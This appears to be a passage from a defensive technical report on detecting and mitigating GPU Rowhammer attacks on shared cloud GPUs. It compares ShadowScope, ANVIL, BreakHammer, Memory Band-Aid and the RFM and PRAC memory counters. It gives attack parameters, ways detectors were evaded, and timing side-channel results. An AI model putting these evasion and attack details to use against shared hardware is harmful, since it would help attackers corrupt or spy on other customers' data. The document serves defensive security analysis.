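ShadowScope's response to an alarm also suits this situation poorly. It stops the kernel whose trace deviates, which here belongs to the victim, while the attacker's program would keep running. An attacker who only wanted to interrupt the service could therefore trigger alarms on purpose. For hammering, the operator would need to respond to an alarm by examining the other customers on the card.

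### The counter interface on recent GPUs

ShadowScope reads its counters through the Event API, a part of CUPTI that NVIDIA has now withdrawn. NVIDIA states that the API does not support GPUs with compute capability 7.5 or higher. Compute capability is NVIDIA's version number for hardware features, and 7.5 corresponds to Turing, the generation before Ampere. The API therefore does not support any of the GPUs on which researchers have flipped bits.

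It is also unclear how the team collected its readings on the RTX 4060, an even newer card from the Ada generation. The team used CUDA 12.3, and NVIDIA's list of supported hardware for that version includes only the older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations under the Event API. It lists Ada only under newer interfaces. The team may have used a newer interface and kept the old counter names, for which NVIDIA publishes a conversion table. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so anyone trying to reproduce the result should first ask how the readings were collected.

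NVIDIA is removing the interface even for older cards. According to its *Release Notes*, CUDA 12.8 deprecated the interface and CUDA 13.0 dropped it, so calls now return an error. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *CUPTI Event API Fails with Error CUPTI_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED on V100*, describes the same problem on a V100 with a 580-series driver. The answer there is to use a 575 driver or earlier. An operator would be unwise to keep an old driver on a shared server just for this detector, since attacks such as GPUBreach exploit driver bugs.

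NVIDIA offers two replacements. Range Profiling gives totals for a kernel or a chosen section of code, which would allow only a cruder comparison. PM Sampling takes readings at fixed intervals and is closer to what ShadowScope needs. It works on Turing and later cards and can measure DRAM read bandwidth as a percentage of the maximum.

Moving ShadowScope to PM Sampling would require new tests:

- The chosen counters must all fit into a single pass, because PM Sampling cannot combine several runs.
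- NVIDIA's table of useful metrics has no count of compare-and-swap operations, so the markers might not show up. It does include a measure of kernel launches, which might serve instead.
- On the A100, the sampling interval follows the chip's clock. The trace would therefore stretch or shrink when the clock frequency changed, even if the program behaved normally.
- On large, busy chips, the readings can overflow the hardware buffer at high sampling rates.

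### 57,600 false alarms a day

Suppose an operator solved these problems and obtained one verdict per minute from each of 1,000 GPUs, with the same 4% false-positive rate. The number of false alarms would be

1,000 × 60 × 24 × 0.04 = 57,600 per day.

The detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1.4 million to reduce false alarms to one a day. A test with 100 normal traces per program could not establish such a low rate, because it can only measure the rate in steps of one in 100.

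If an attacker hammered one of the 1,000 GPUs all day and the detector caught it every minute, the 1,440 correct alarms would make up only about one in 41 of the day's alarms.

The operator could wait for several alarms in a row from the same GPU. If verdicts were independent, the number of false alarms would fall quickly:

| Alarms in a row required | False alarms per day at 4% | Shortest attack that would trigger the alarm |
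|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,600 | About 1 minute |
| 2 | 2,304 | About 2 minutes |
| 3 | 92 | About 3 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | About 4 minutes |

The average rate understates the number of false alarms. If one GPU in seven ran a program with a 12% rate, like huffman, those GPUs alone would cause about 43 false alarms a day under the four-alarm rule, even if their verdicts were independent.

Requiring more alarms also makes the detector slower. A detector that takes four minutes would be quick enough to catch the four-day search that GPUThor needs with ECC on. With ECC off, the complete attack takes 1.1 minutes and would finish before the second or third alarm.

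Another option is to rank GPUs by alarms per hour. A healthy GPU would average 2.4, one running huffman about seven, and one under continuous attack about 60. A long search would stand out unless harmless GPUs also produced alarms continuously. A harmless GPU would do so if its workload changed and no longer matched its reference traces, which is likely to happen often when it serves a language model.

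### Batch sizes and prompt lengths

ShadowScope's benchmarks repeat a fixed calculation, while a language model's work depends on its users' requests. A serving program usually processes requests from several users together in a batch. It first processes each prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answers one token at a time. Requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish.

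At every token, the GPU reads not only the model's weights but also the stored intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the key-value cache. Suppose that the 7-billion-weight model from the earlier bandwidth example has 32 layers and stores two sets of 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. The key-value cache then grows by about half a megabyte per token. On an A6000, two ordinary situations would differ as follows:

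| Situation | Weights read | Key-value cache read | Shortest time per token step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation of 100 tokens | 14 GB | 0.05 GB | 18 milliseconds |
| 16 conversations of 2,000 tokens each | 14 GB | 17 GB | 40 milliseconds |

A reference trace from the first situation would fit the second badly, because some kernels would run much longer and read far more data. Cross-correlation can't correct for the longer run times because it shifts a trace without stretching it. Software libraries may also choose different kernels for different batch sizes, so the sequence of segments could change.

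The rule of four consecutive mismatches would do little to prevent false alarms. A larger batch usually lasts for many tokens, and four token steps take less than a fifth of a second, so the detector would soon raise an alarm just because the service had become busier.

The operator could partly solve this by using ShadowScope's markers to identify the batch size and text length and select a matching reference. But with 64 batch sizes and 32 ranges of total text length, the operator would need 2,048 references for each version of the model on each type of card. They would also have to record these again after any software update that changed the kernels.

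The kernels may be too short to provide enough readings. If the model runs ten kernels per layer, 320 kernels run in the 18 milliseconds, each lasting about 57 microseconds on average. To collect 50 readings per kernel, the detector would have to take one roughly every microsecond. Even Nsight Systems at its maximum rate would collect only 11. Treating a whole token step as one segment would allow enough readings, but a brief disturbance would then affect the score less.

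Running a fixed test prompt by itself at regular intervals might be more practical. The batch size and text length would always be the same, so each combination of model, software and card would need only one set of references. Generating five tokens a minute would take about 90 milliseconds, or 0.15% of the GPU's time. This would reduce false alarms from changing requests, but the profiler still would not register another customer's reads.

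### ShadowScope+

Almusaddar and colleagues also propose a hardware version, ShadowScope+, to overcome the limits of CUPTI. Each processor core would have a unit with eight counters. After each sampling period, these units would send their readings to a validator elsewhere on the chip, which would add them up and compare the totals with a stored reference. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the validator would stop the kernel and notify the CPU. This design would allow faster sampling and remove the need for the driver to check the readings.

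ShadowScope tested the design in a simulator configured as a GTX 480, a much older and smaller GPU with 15 cores. The design slowed six programs by an average of 4.6%, ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet, a small neural network. Most of the slowdown came from moving readings and references over connections that the programs also use, so memory-intensive programs slowed down more. The extra circuits would increase the chip's area by about 0.03%.

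At the average slowdown, an operator with 1,000 fully used GPUs would need about 48 more to do the same work, and at CifarNet's slowdown, about 101 more. That is similar to the overhead of ECC, which also corrects errors.

The ShadowScope+ simulation tested two kinds of attack, redirected programs and skipped neural-network layers. It did not test hammering, and the team reported no false-positive rate. In one test of redirected programs, the altered kernels had similarity scores below 0.09, so they differed greatly from the originals. A hammered model would run the same kernels as before, at least until a flipped bit changed its behaviour. The counters in the proposed units also measure events inside the processor cores, such as instructions and hits in the small cache, and do not record which DRAM rows open.

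Neither design appears to have a later version. Nazaraliyev and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote ShadowScope, still cited the 2025 preprint in October 2026. Operators could not add ShadowScope+ to existing cards, because NVIDIA would have to build it into new chips.

### Other GPU anomaly detectors

Several other projects from 2025 and 2026 look for unusual GPU behaviour in ordinary NVML readings.

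*eACGM* (2025) monitors machine-learning systems without changing their code. To detect hardware problems, it clusters readings such as utilization, memory use and temperature, and treats outliers as anomalies. In a test where several processes competed for the same GPUs, it was the most accurate of seven methods, but its accuracy of 65.12% is too low for a security alarm, and the test did not involve hammering.

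*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a much more accurate classifier, which uses nine NVML readings, taken once a second, to determine whether a GPU is training a model. The dataset covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 264 runs of language models answering requests. The classifier was correct 98.2% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. At that rate, checking 1,000 GPUs once a minute would produce about 44,000 false alarms a day if none of them ever trained a model. The operator can raise the decision threshold to reduce that number, but the classifier would then miss more training runs.

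When Rahman and Tajdari trained classifiers on gaming cards, the classifiers often had an accuracy below 50% on data-centre cards. An operator who wants to train a similar classifier on hammering should therefore collect examples on the type of card it will monitor. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguised training runs, and their best classifier detected fewer than 90% of the runs in five of them. An attacker could disguise hammering more easily, because it doesn't require the large amount of energy that makes training hard to hide.

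Of these projects, only Benda, Kurshan and Franzon's *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) includes hammering. They propose a separate security chip attached to the processor and use NVML readings to show what the chip might detect. On an L40S, a data-centre card with GDDR6 memory, they recorded 20 metrics ten times a second for six types of work. Hammering and training both showed about 100% utilization, but hammering used 237 watts and training used 349. The other four types showed 0% utilization and used less than 90 watts.

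This result probably would not carry over to a published attack. ShadowScope's hammering program used a 192-megabyte buffer, four times the size of the shared cache, and the paper describes it as limited by memory bandwidth. GPUHammer uses 24 threads and less than 0.1% of the bandwidth, so it should draw much less power. If ShadowScope's program read its whole buffer in order at about 860 gigabytes per second, it would open each row only around 140 times in 32 milliseconds, unless rows closed between reads. The ECC counters stayed at zero, so either ECC detected no flips or it was off.

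The normal workload was also too easy to distinguish from hammering. The inference program was a two-layer network that paused for 40 milliseconds between batches, which explains its low power. A busy language model keeps the GPU occupied and spends much of its time waiting for memory, as the hammering program did, so it might produce similar readings and trigger a false alarm. Benda and colleagues report no false-positive rate that would show whether this happens.

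Each program also had exclusive use of the card. In earlier runs on shared cards, other users' jobs had raised the utilization of a supposedly idle GPU to 99%. An operator who uses time-slicing would have this problem constantly.

| Detector | Readings | Tested on hammering? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowScope | DRAM and cache counters | Yes, but no flips reported | About 100% true positives, 4% false positives |
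| Benda and colleagues | 20 NVML metrics, 10 times a second | Yes, but with no ECC errors | Six types of work separated on graphs |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 NVML metrics, once a second | No, detects training | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives |
| *eACGM* | NVML metrics | No, detects competing processes | 65.12% accuracy |

A more informative experiment would use an A6000 on which the attack is known to flip bits. Researchers could serve a language model under varying traffic, have a second customer alternate between hammering and harmless memory-intensive programs, and measure how often a detector confused the two. They would need many thousands of harmless runs to tell whether the false-positive rate was low enough for a large fleet.

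## ANVIL: a detector for ordinary computer memory and what GPUs lack

ShadowScope can raise an alarm, but it does not protect the rows under attack. *ANVIL* (Aweke and colleagues, 2016), a detector for ordinary computers, did both nine years earlier. It looks for rows that a program opens too often and recharges their neighbours before any bits flip. It is purely software and ran on existing machines. A GPU version would suit an operator well, but NVIDIA's cards lack most of the hardware features ANVIL relies on.

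### Counting, sampling and refreshing

ANVIL works in three steps:

1. A performance counter in the CPU counts cache misses, which are reads that have to go to DRAM. This costs almost nothing. If there are fewer than 20,000 misses in 6 milliseconds, ANVIL does nothing more.
2. If there are more, the CPU records the addresses of a sample of the misses for another 6 milliseconds. ANVIL works out which rows they belong to and looks for rows that appear too often. It also checks whether the sample contains enough reads from other rows in the same bank, since a row normally reopens only after another row has taken its place in the buffer.
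3. ANVIL reads the rows next to each suspicious row. Opening a row recharges its cells, so an ordinary read is enough to refresh it.

ANVIL therefore needs about 12 milliseconds to detect a fast attack, or up to 18 milliseconds if the attack starts partway through a counting period. Computers at the time had a refresh window of 64 milliseconds. On a standard set of benchmarks, Aweke and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 1% and a false-positive rate below 1%.

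A false alarm from ANVIL does almost no harm. It makes ANVIL refresh rows needlessly, which takes a few reads of well under a microsecond each, but it doesn't stop any program or require an administrator to investigate. Even if 1% of all 6-millisecond periods ended in a false alarm, these needless refreshes would happen less than twice a second.

### How attackers got past it

The bank check in the second step was meant to reduce false alarms, but it turned out to be a weakness. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) showed that on some computers an attacker can flip bits by reading from a single row. The memory controllers in these computers automatically close rows early, so the attacker does not need a second row. ANVIL then finds no suspicious activity elsewhere in the bank and does not flag the attack. The attacker has to search for longer,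 an expected 56 minutes instead of 17 on one test machine.

Gruss and colleagues also ran their attack inside an enclave, a protected area whose activity Intel's processors leave out of the counters for individual programs. CPU counters miss some other memory traffic, such as accesses by network cards that read and write memory directly. Changing the detector's threshold does not help it detect accesses that the counters miss.

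ANVIL's threshold is also out of date. It is 20,000 misses in 6 milliseconds, or about 213,000 in a 64-millisecond refresh window. *Memory Band-Aid* (Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of ten DDR4 modules in which bits flipped after 7,000 to 31,000 activations per aggressor row. An attacker who uses nine rows to get past TRR would need 63,000 activations in total on the weakest module, less than a third of ANVIL's threshold.

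A lower threshold would flag more ordinary programs. *BreakHammer* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2024) counted how often eight memory-intensive CPU benchmarks reopen rows. On average, 762 rows opened more than 512 times within 64 milliseconds. We can't tell from these CPU counts whether an alarm at 5,000 activations would be practical, because they don't show how many of those rows opened that often.

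In *CAn't Touch This*, Brasser, Davi and colleagues (2016) criticized defences based on performance counters as heuristic. Instead of detecting attacks, they kept the operating-system kernel's memory physically apart from that of ordinary programs. Gruss and colleagues also got around this defence, by flipping bits in the code of an ordinary program that runs with administrator rights.

### Slowing suspicious programs

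Some later projects accepted false alarms and tried to make them less harmful. Singh and Rebeiro (2021) point out in *LEASH* that attacks are so rare that a detector disturbs harmless programs more often than it stops an attack. Many earlier detectors killed a flagged program or moved it to another processor. LEASH instead reduces the program's share of processor time by about 10% at a time and restores it once the counter readings return to normal. In tests, ordinary programs slowed by less than 1% on average. The seven attacks used to test LEASH included Rowhammer.

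BreakHammer, a proposed addition to the memory controller, slows memory requests instead. It works alongside a defence that already refreshes endangered rows. Each time that defence acts, BreakHammer raises each running thread's score in proportion to the activations the thread caused. A thread becomes a suspect if its score reaches 32 within a 64-millisecond period and is more than 65% above the average of all threads. BreakHammer then cuts the thread's limit on outstanding cache misses to a tenth, and restores the full limit after one period in which the thread is not a suspect.

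Canpolat and colleagues simulated a four-core processor running one attacker and three harmless programs. BreakHammer slowed the attacker in all 90 simulations. The harmless programs ran 85% faster on average with BreakHammer than without it, because the memory spent less time on protective refreshes.

The BreakHammer paper also simulates 90 combinations of programs without an attacker. For memory in which bits flip after about 1,000 activations, BreakHammer wrongly flagged a harmless program in 2.2% of the simulations. Across all the settings tested, down to memory in which bits flip after only 64 activations, the figure was 18.7%. A detector that killed programs at that rate would be unusable. Average performance did not fall with BreakHammer, and it rose by 0.7% at the most sensitive setting. Some programs still ran slower, and in the worst case the slowdown of the hardest-hit program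 grew by 36%.

The comparison with the average would work poorly on a shared GPU. Suppose that two customers use a card and have scores *s* and *b*. BreakHammer would suspect the first customer only if

*s* > 1.65 × (*s* + *b*) / 2, which means *s* > 4.7 × *b*.

A customer using the whole card alone would always equal the average and so would never become a suspect. BreakHammer can tolerate this because the defence underneath it keeps refreshing the rows at risk. The A6000 lacks a reliable defence of this kind, since attackers can overload its TRR.

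### Limiting every untrusted program

Memory Band-Aid limits memory access instead of detecting attacks. The operating system tells the memory controller which programs are untrusted, and the controller limits how fast each of their threads can access any one bank. If the limit is low enough, no row can reach the number of activations that flips a bit. There are no false alarms, but the limit applies to every untrusted program.

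Current processors can limit a program's total memory traffic but not its traffic to each bank. Fiedler and colleagues therefore measured the cost of a total limit strict enough to be safe, and estimated the cost of limits per bank:

| Limit | 17 desktop tasks, average | Program that only reads memory |
|---|---|---|
| Per bank, on future hardware | 0% to 9.4% slower, depending on the computer | Up to 5.1 times as long |
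| Total, on current AMD processors | About 5 times as long | 190 to 349 times as long |

Individual tasks differ widely from the averages. On one AMD computer, a numerical benchmark would take more than twice as long even with per-bank limits. On the two Intel machines, the strictest total limit available was too loose to stop an attack.

*Defending against Rowhammer in the kernel* (Corbet, 2016) describes an earlier proposal for Linux, whose effectiveness was still unproven when the article was written. It would have paused a program once its total cache misses exceeded 97,600. According to Fiedler and colleagues, this limit was already too restrictive for real programs at the time, and current memory would require one about ten times lower.

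On an A6000, limiting activations per bank would not slow some customers' programs at all but would slow others a great deal. A program that streams data at full bandwidth causes about 21,500 activations per bank in each 22-millisecond refresh window. GPUThor can direct roughly a quarter of its activations at the aggressor row, so it would need about 45,000 to 55,000 activations in the bank to reach the 12,300 that flipped the weakest cell in the GPUHammer tests. A limit of 30,000 per window would therefore stop GPUThor from flipping that cell and would not slow the streaming program.

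The limit would slow programs with irregular lookups much more, possibly over sixteenfold, because they can cause up to 500,000 activations per bank in each window. It would protect the card only as long as TRR forced attackers to use most of their activations on decoys. A limit that did not depend on TRR would have to be below 12,000, which would cut the streaming program's bandwidth by almost half.

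### What a GPU version of ANVIL would need

**A useful first count.** GPU counters can measure memory traffic continuously, but ordinary GPU programs cause so much of it that ANVIL's first step would filter out very little, and its second step would have to run almost all the time. A program reading at an A6000's full bandwidth would pass ANVIL's threshold of 20,000 in less than a microsecond. In 6 milliseconds, it would make 144 million 32-byte reads, while GPUHammer causes about 107,000 activations.

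Intel's processors can sample cache misses and record their addresses. NVIDIA's public tools do not appear to offer an equivalent, and adding probes to a customer's program slows it down.

The hardware might also have to take many samples. If GPUHammer runs alone in its time slice, 1,000 samples would include about 40 from each of its 24 rows. An attacker could dilute these samples by streaming harmless data at nearly full bandwidth while hammering. The GPU would then have to record about 15 million addresses per second to get ten samples from each row within one refresh window. But the streaming would compete with the hammering for access to the bank, which might weaken the attack.

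On an ordinary computer, the operating system knows the physical address behind every address a program uses, and researchers have worked out how physical addresses map to banks and rows on many processors. NVIDIA hides physical addresses even from privileged software, so an operator would have to use timing to infer the map from addresses to rows. Lin and colleagues noticed that very large memory allocations end up in the same place on every run, so the operator could perhaps reuse one map.

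Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver could randomize this placement to make attacks harder. That would also make the operator's map useless, unless the driver translated addresses for the monitor. The driver sets up the page tables and NVIDIA knows how its chips arrange memory, so NVIDIA could build this translation into the driver without giving customers access to it.

As in ordinary computer memory, a detector could refresh a chosen row on a GPU by reading it, as long as the read bypasses the caches, but doing so in time is difficult. With time-slicing, a refresh program would have to wait for the attacker's slice to end, which can take several refresh windows. The rows in danger may also belong to another customer or hold page tables, and an ordinary program cannot read those. The driver would have to interrupt the attacker, or perhaps use the card's copy engines, which move data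 without running a GPU kernel.

The refresh itself would take less than a microsecond, even if the driver opened seven rows on each side of the aggressor to cover the most distant victims found so far.

A GPU detector would have to react before the weakest memory cell flips. At GPUHammer's rate of about 16,000 activations per window, that takes roughly 17 milliseconds, so ANVIL's reaction time of 12 milliseconds would usually be fast enough. But GPUThor can reach the same number of activations in 2.5 milliseconds. Software on the host computer would probably be too slow to stop it, because NVIDIA's driver takes up to 10 milliseconds just to stop GPU kernels after an uncorrectable error.

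| Requirement | Ordinary computer | NVIDIA GPU | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count that singles out suspicious programs | Cache-miss counter | Ordinary traffic hides hammering | New hardware that counts activations |
| Sampled addresses | Built into Intel's processors | No public equivalent | New hardware, unless the chips have an undocumented feature |
| Map from addresses to rows | Operating system and published research | Secret, but attackers can infer it from timing | Driver |
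| Refresh of a chosen row | Ordinary read | Needs access to all memory during another customer's slice | Driver |
| Reaction before the first flip | About 12 milliseconds | As little as 2.5 milliseconds | Probably new hardware |

A new driver could therefore provide the map and the refresh, but it could not identify which rows to refresh. That requires a count of row activations, which would have to come from the memory chips or their controller.

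NVIDIA could also use the driver to separate customers' data, as Brasser and colleagues did with the operating-system kernel. Lin and colleagues think several such methods could protect GPUs if NVIDIA's driver supported them. Leaving seven rows empty between customers in each of the A6000's roughly 384 banks would use only about 5.5 megabytes per boundary. The driver would have to give each customer a contiguous range of rows, which might waste more memory than the empty rows themselves. The driver would also have to separate the page tables from all customers' data.

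### What each response costs when the alarm is false

Detectors with many false alarms can still be useful if the response is mild. In the earlier example, a detector with a 4% false-positive rate checked 1,000 GPUs once a minute and raised 57,600 false alarms a day. The cost depends almost entirely on what happens after each one:

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost per day to the fleet |
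|---|---|---|
| Refresh the neighbouring rows | About a microsecond | Less than a second |
| Move the job to another card | About 3 seconds | 48 GPU-hours, or 0.2% |
| Slow the job to a tenth of its speed for a minute | 54 seconds of work | 864 GPU-hours, or 3.6% |
| Kill the job | Half an hour of lost work | 28,800 GPU-hours, or 120% |

The figures for moving a job assume the software can pause it and copy 48 gigabytes out and back in at 32 gigabytes per second. The half hour of work lost by killing a job is based on an assumption about how often jobs save their progress. Under these assumptions, killing every flagged job would destroy more work than the whole fleet can do in a day.

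Slowing a customer stops an attack only if it reduces the rate of memory requests. LEASH gives a suspect less processor time, which would not work well on time-sliced GPUs. If the driver cut an attacker's slice from 250 milliseconds to 25, the attacker could still hammer at full speed for a complete refresh window. Searching the card for weak cells would take ten times as long, but flipping a known one would be just as easy. With GPUThor, even a 3-millisecond slice might be long enough to flip a bit. Cutting the rate of memory requests tenfold, by contrast, would keep GPUThor just below the 12,300 activations that the weakest known cell needed.

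Once a suspected attacker is moved to another card, they can no longer use what they learned about the weak cells on the old one. On an A6000, that sets an attacker back about four days with ECC on, but only about 20 seconds with ECC off. The move may also place the attacker beside a new victim, so an operator would need to reserve some cards for flagged customers. At a 4% false-positive rate, a harmless customer would trigger 58 alarms a day, far too many to move them each time. The operator could wait for several alarms in a row before moving a customer and slow the flagged job in the meantime.

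Mild responses can leak information because they cause delays that other programs may notice. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack called LeakyHammer, which measures the delays from Rowhammer defences in computer memory. Two programs that were not supposed to communicate could use these delays to exchange 39,000 to 49,000 bits per second. In another test, a program could identify websites from the protective actions they triggered. If a GPU driver refreshed rows or slowed customers automatically, NVIDIA would have to check whether one customer could learn about another in the same way.

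Temporarily slowing a customer can also help an operator decide whether an alarm is real. Suppose ECC is on and a memory test keeps reading the card at a steady rate. If the corrected errors stop whenever the operator slows a particular customer and return when that customer is back at full speed, hammering is a more likely cause than a worn card. The operator would then have a much better reason to remove that customer than the original alarm alone.

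## Activation counters inside the memory system

A GPU version of ANVIL would need to count row activations, and the memory industry has standardized two ways to do this. Refresh Management (RFM) counts the activations in each bank, and Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) counts them for each row. Both exist to prevent bit flips, but an operator could also use the counts to detect hammering.

### RFM: one count per bank

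With RFM, the memory controller makes time for extra refreshes and the chip chooses which rows to refresh. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not so Refreshing*, describe the usual process:

1. A counter records how many row activations a region of memory receives. The region is a bank or part of one.
2. When the counter reaches a first threshold, the controller can send an RFM command. The chip then refreshes the rows that its own sampler considers at risk.
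3. Every RFM command or ordinary refresh lowers the counter by a fixed amount.
4. If the controller postpones the command and the counter reaches a second, higher threshold, the region accepts no more accesses until a refresh lowers the counter.

TRR performs its extra refreshes on a fixed schedule, so an attacker can hammer between them. RFM adds refreshes when a bank is busy, and the second threshold limits how busy the bank can get. But the counter gives the same total for 1,000 activations of one row as for one activation each of 1,000 rows, so the chip still has to estimate which rows are in danger.

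Manufacturers can vary the scheme a good deal. Some use a single threshold, and some rely on ordinary refreshes instead of RFM commands.

### PRAC: one count per row

PRAC removes the guesswork. Each row has a few extra memory cells that hold its own activation count, and the chip updates the count every time it closes the row. *QPRAC* (2025) and *Loaded Dice* (2026) set out what happens when a count gets too high:

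1. The chip sends an alert signal to the memory controller.
2. The controller can continue with normal commands for up to 180 nanoseconds.
3. It then sends one, two or four RFM commands, depending on the configuration. Each stops all traffic on that memory channel for 350 nanoseconds while the chip refreshes the endangered rows.
4. The chip can send its next alert only after a set number of further activations.

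According to *ScaleDisturb* (2026), the system can set the alert level at 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the threshold. A lower setting gives more safety margin but produces more alerts.

*PVAC* (2026) proposes counting disturbances for each victim row instead. An operator could use this count to identify the data at risk, even when the hammering comes from both sides.

Another approach puts the tracking in the memory controller. *DREAM* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2025) uses a command called Directed Refresh Management (DRFM), with which the controller specifies the aggressor row whose neighbours the chip needs to refresh. This would suit a GPU maker that wanted to report attacks, because the controller is on the GPU and has already identified the suspicious row.

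### Which memory and which GPUs include them

The standards for GDDR6, HBM3, DDR5 and several kinds of low-power memory include RFM, according to Nazaraliyev and colleagues. StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025) reports that HBM4 includes DRFM. PRAC entered the DDR5 standard in 2024, and JEDEC, which writes these standards, said then that work was under way to add PRAC to other types of memory. Neither JEDEC's announcement nor the published GPU attack papers name a GPU that has PRAC.

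A feature in a standard may also be missing or switched off in a product. The best evidence on actual GPUs comes from *Not so Refreshing*, which found signs of RFM on all the cards it tested: two RTX 4060s, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 3070 Ti. It also found signs of it on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share low-power memory.

The paper describes the memory on all four cards as GDDR6, but Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence of RFM in "some GDDR6X-based chips". Each description is probably right for some of the cards, because NVIDIA sells the desktop RTX 3080 and 3070 Ti with GDDR6X and the RTX 4060 with GDDR6.

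Nobody appears to have tested the A6000 for RFM, but in GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues came close to the maximum activation rate of a bank, which suggests that the card does not block busy banks. RFM could help explain why Ada-generation cards such as the L4 and L40 have shown no flips while the A6000 has shown many. Lin and colleagues consider this possible but also mention differences in TRR.

### Inferring the counters from delays

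NVIDIA does not document how its cards use RFM, so Nazaraliyev and colleagues had to infer it from timing. They first modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to learn the physical addresses behind a program's data, then worked out which addresses share a bank. Next they ran two small GPU kernels at the same time. One kept reading a single address, and the other measured how long its own reads took:

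| Location of the two addresses | Effect on the measured reads |
|---|---|
| Different banks | None |
| Same bank, different part | Small, irregular delays |
| Same bank, same part | Delays several times as long as a normal read |

The team attributes the short delays to the two kernels competing for the bank's row buffer, and the long ones to RFM blocking. The long delays showed that each bank has more than one counter. Each bank has three parts on the RTX 4060 and two on the other two models, with one counter per part.

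Long delays occurred even when both kernels read the same row. This is possible because the memory controller closes rows quickly, after about 100 clock cycles on the RTX 3070 Ti, so repeated reads of one row can reopen it each time. A GPU detector should therefore not copy ANVIL's rule that an attack must involve a second busy row in the same bank.

A single thread was enough to trigger the blocking. If these cards have similar timings to the A6000, one thread causes only about five activations between two refresh commands, compared with up to 24 in GPUHammer. In that case, the blocking threshold on the tested cards must be quite low. The evidence is indirect because the team measured delays rather than reading the counters, and the paper does not report the thresholds.

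### How the counters leak information

Customers with data in the same part of a bank share a counter. When one customer's activity raises the counter, another customer's reads take longer, and a spy can use those delays to learn what the first customer is doing.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the delays while other programs ran and trained classifiers to recognize the patterns. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100% and combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases that the classifier finds.

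| What the spy identified | Choices | Hardware | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program | 20 | Four graphics cards | 89% to 95% |
| 3D character being drawn | 40 | Four graphics cards | 94% to 98% |
| CPU benchmark | 25 | Jetson | 94% |
| Website | 50 | Jetson | 92% |
| Online video | 20 | Jetson | 88% |

The team did not try to identify language models or their prompts. In a separate test, two cooperating programs used the delays to send each other messages. They reached 55 kilobytes per second through one bank of an RTX 4060, with 0.68% of the bits wrong.

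The attacks on graphics cards relied on Multi-Process Service to run the spy's and the victim's kernels at the same time. Time-slicing would make them much harder, because the blocking was no longer measurable after 3 microseconds. Multi-Instance GPU might remove the leak, since it gives each customer a separate memory controller, but only a few data-centre cards support it.

PRAC may have the same problem. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect their attacks to extend to it, and *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes timing attacks on PRAC-based defences and proposes a countermeasure.

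### A benchmark that took 4.8 times as long

An attacker can also trigger the blocking on purpose to slow down other customers. On an RTX 4060, the team ran a 3D-rendering benchmark that normally takes 23 minutes. With the attacking program running beside it, it took 1 hour and 52 minutes, or just over 4.8 times as long. Some parts took up to seven times as long.

The attacker used only 192 threads on one and a half of the card's 24 processor cores, so a graph of core activity would hardly show the attack. The paper does not describe a control run with the same amount of memory traffic but no blocking, so ordinary competition for the banks may have caused some of the slowdown.

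An operator serving a model would at least notice slower answers. If the time per token rose several-fold without more requests or longer prompts, and returned to normal whenever a particular customer's program stopped, the operator would have reason to investigate that customer. The slowdown alone would not show whether the customer was trying to flip bits.

PRAC has a similar weakness, which gets worse as the alert threshold falls. Suppose an attacker activates one row every 45 nanoseconds, the maximum rate on the A6000, and each alert stops the channel for 350 nanoseconds. With a threshold of 5,000 activations, alerts would stop the channel 0.16% of the time. With a threshold of 100, they would stop it 7% of the time, or 24% if each alert led to four RFM commands. The weakest known cell on the A6000 withstands more than 5,000 activations, so a similar card could use the higher threshold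 and avoid most of this problem.

### What the counting costs

PRAC slows memory slightly even when nobody is attacking, because the chip needs time to update a count whenever it closes a row. In DDR5, the minimum time between closing one row and opening another rises from 16 to 36 nanoseconds. Other steps become shorter, so the minimum time between two activations in the same bank rises only from 48 to 52 nanoseconds.

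Researchers disagree about how much this slows programs. In one simulation, CPU programs slowed by an average of 9.7%. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, found that the simulator had mistakenly applied PRAC's longer times but not its shorter ones. Correcting this reduced the slowdown to 5.8%. They then set real Intel computers to PRAC's timings and ran 23 standard benchmarks. The average slowdown was 1.06% and the highest was 3.28%.

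The real-hardware result seems more reliable, although two team members work for Samsung, a memory maker that helped fund the study. The test ran ordinary memory chips with PRAC's timings, so it did not include any slowdown from alerts.

Several redesigns try to reduce the cost further:

| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRAC timings | Real Intel computers | 1.06% slower on average |
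| Counts stored apart from the data rows | CPU simulation | Faster than standard PRAC, but over 10% more energy |
| *PRACtical* | Simulation | As fast as memory without protection, and 20% less energy than standard PRAC |
| RFM with an improved sampler | CPU simulation | No noticeable slowdown if flips need 2,000 activations or more, 2.9% if they need 500 |

The second row comes from *CnC-PRAC* (2025), which summarizes an earlier design, and the third from *PRACtical* (2025). The last is from *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024). In that paper's simulation, the programs that used memory most heavily slowed down far more than average at the strictest setting, by up to 14.9%.

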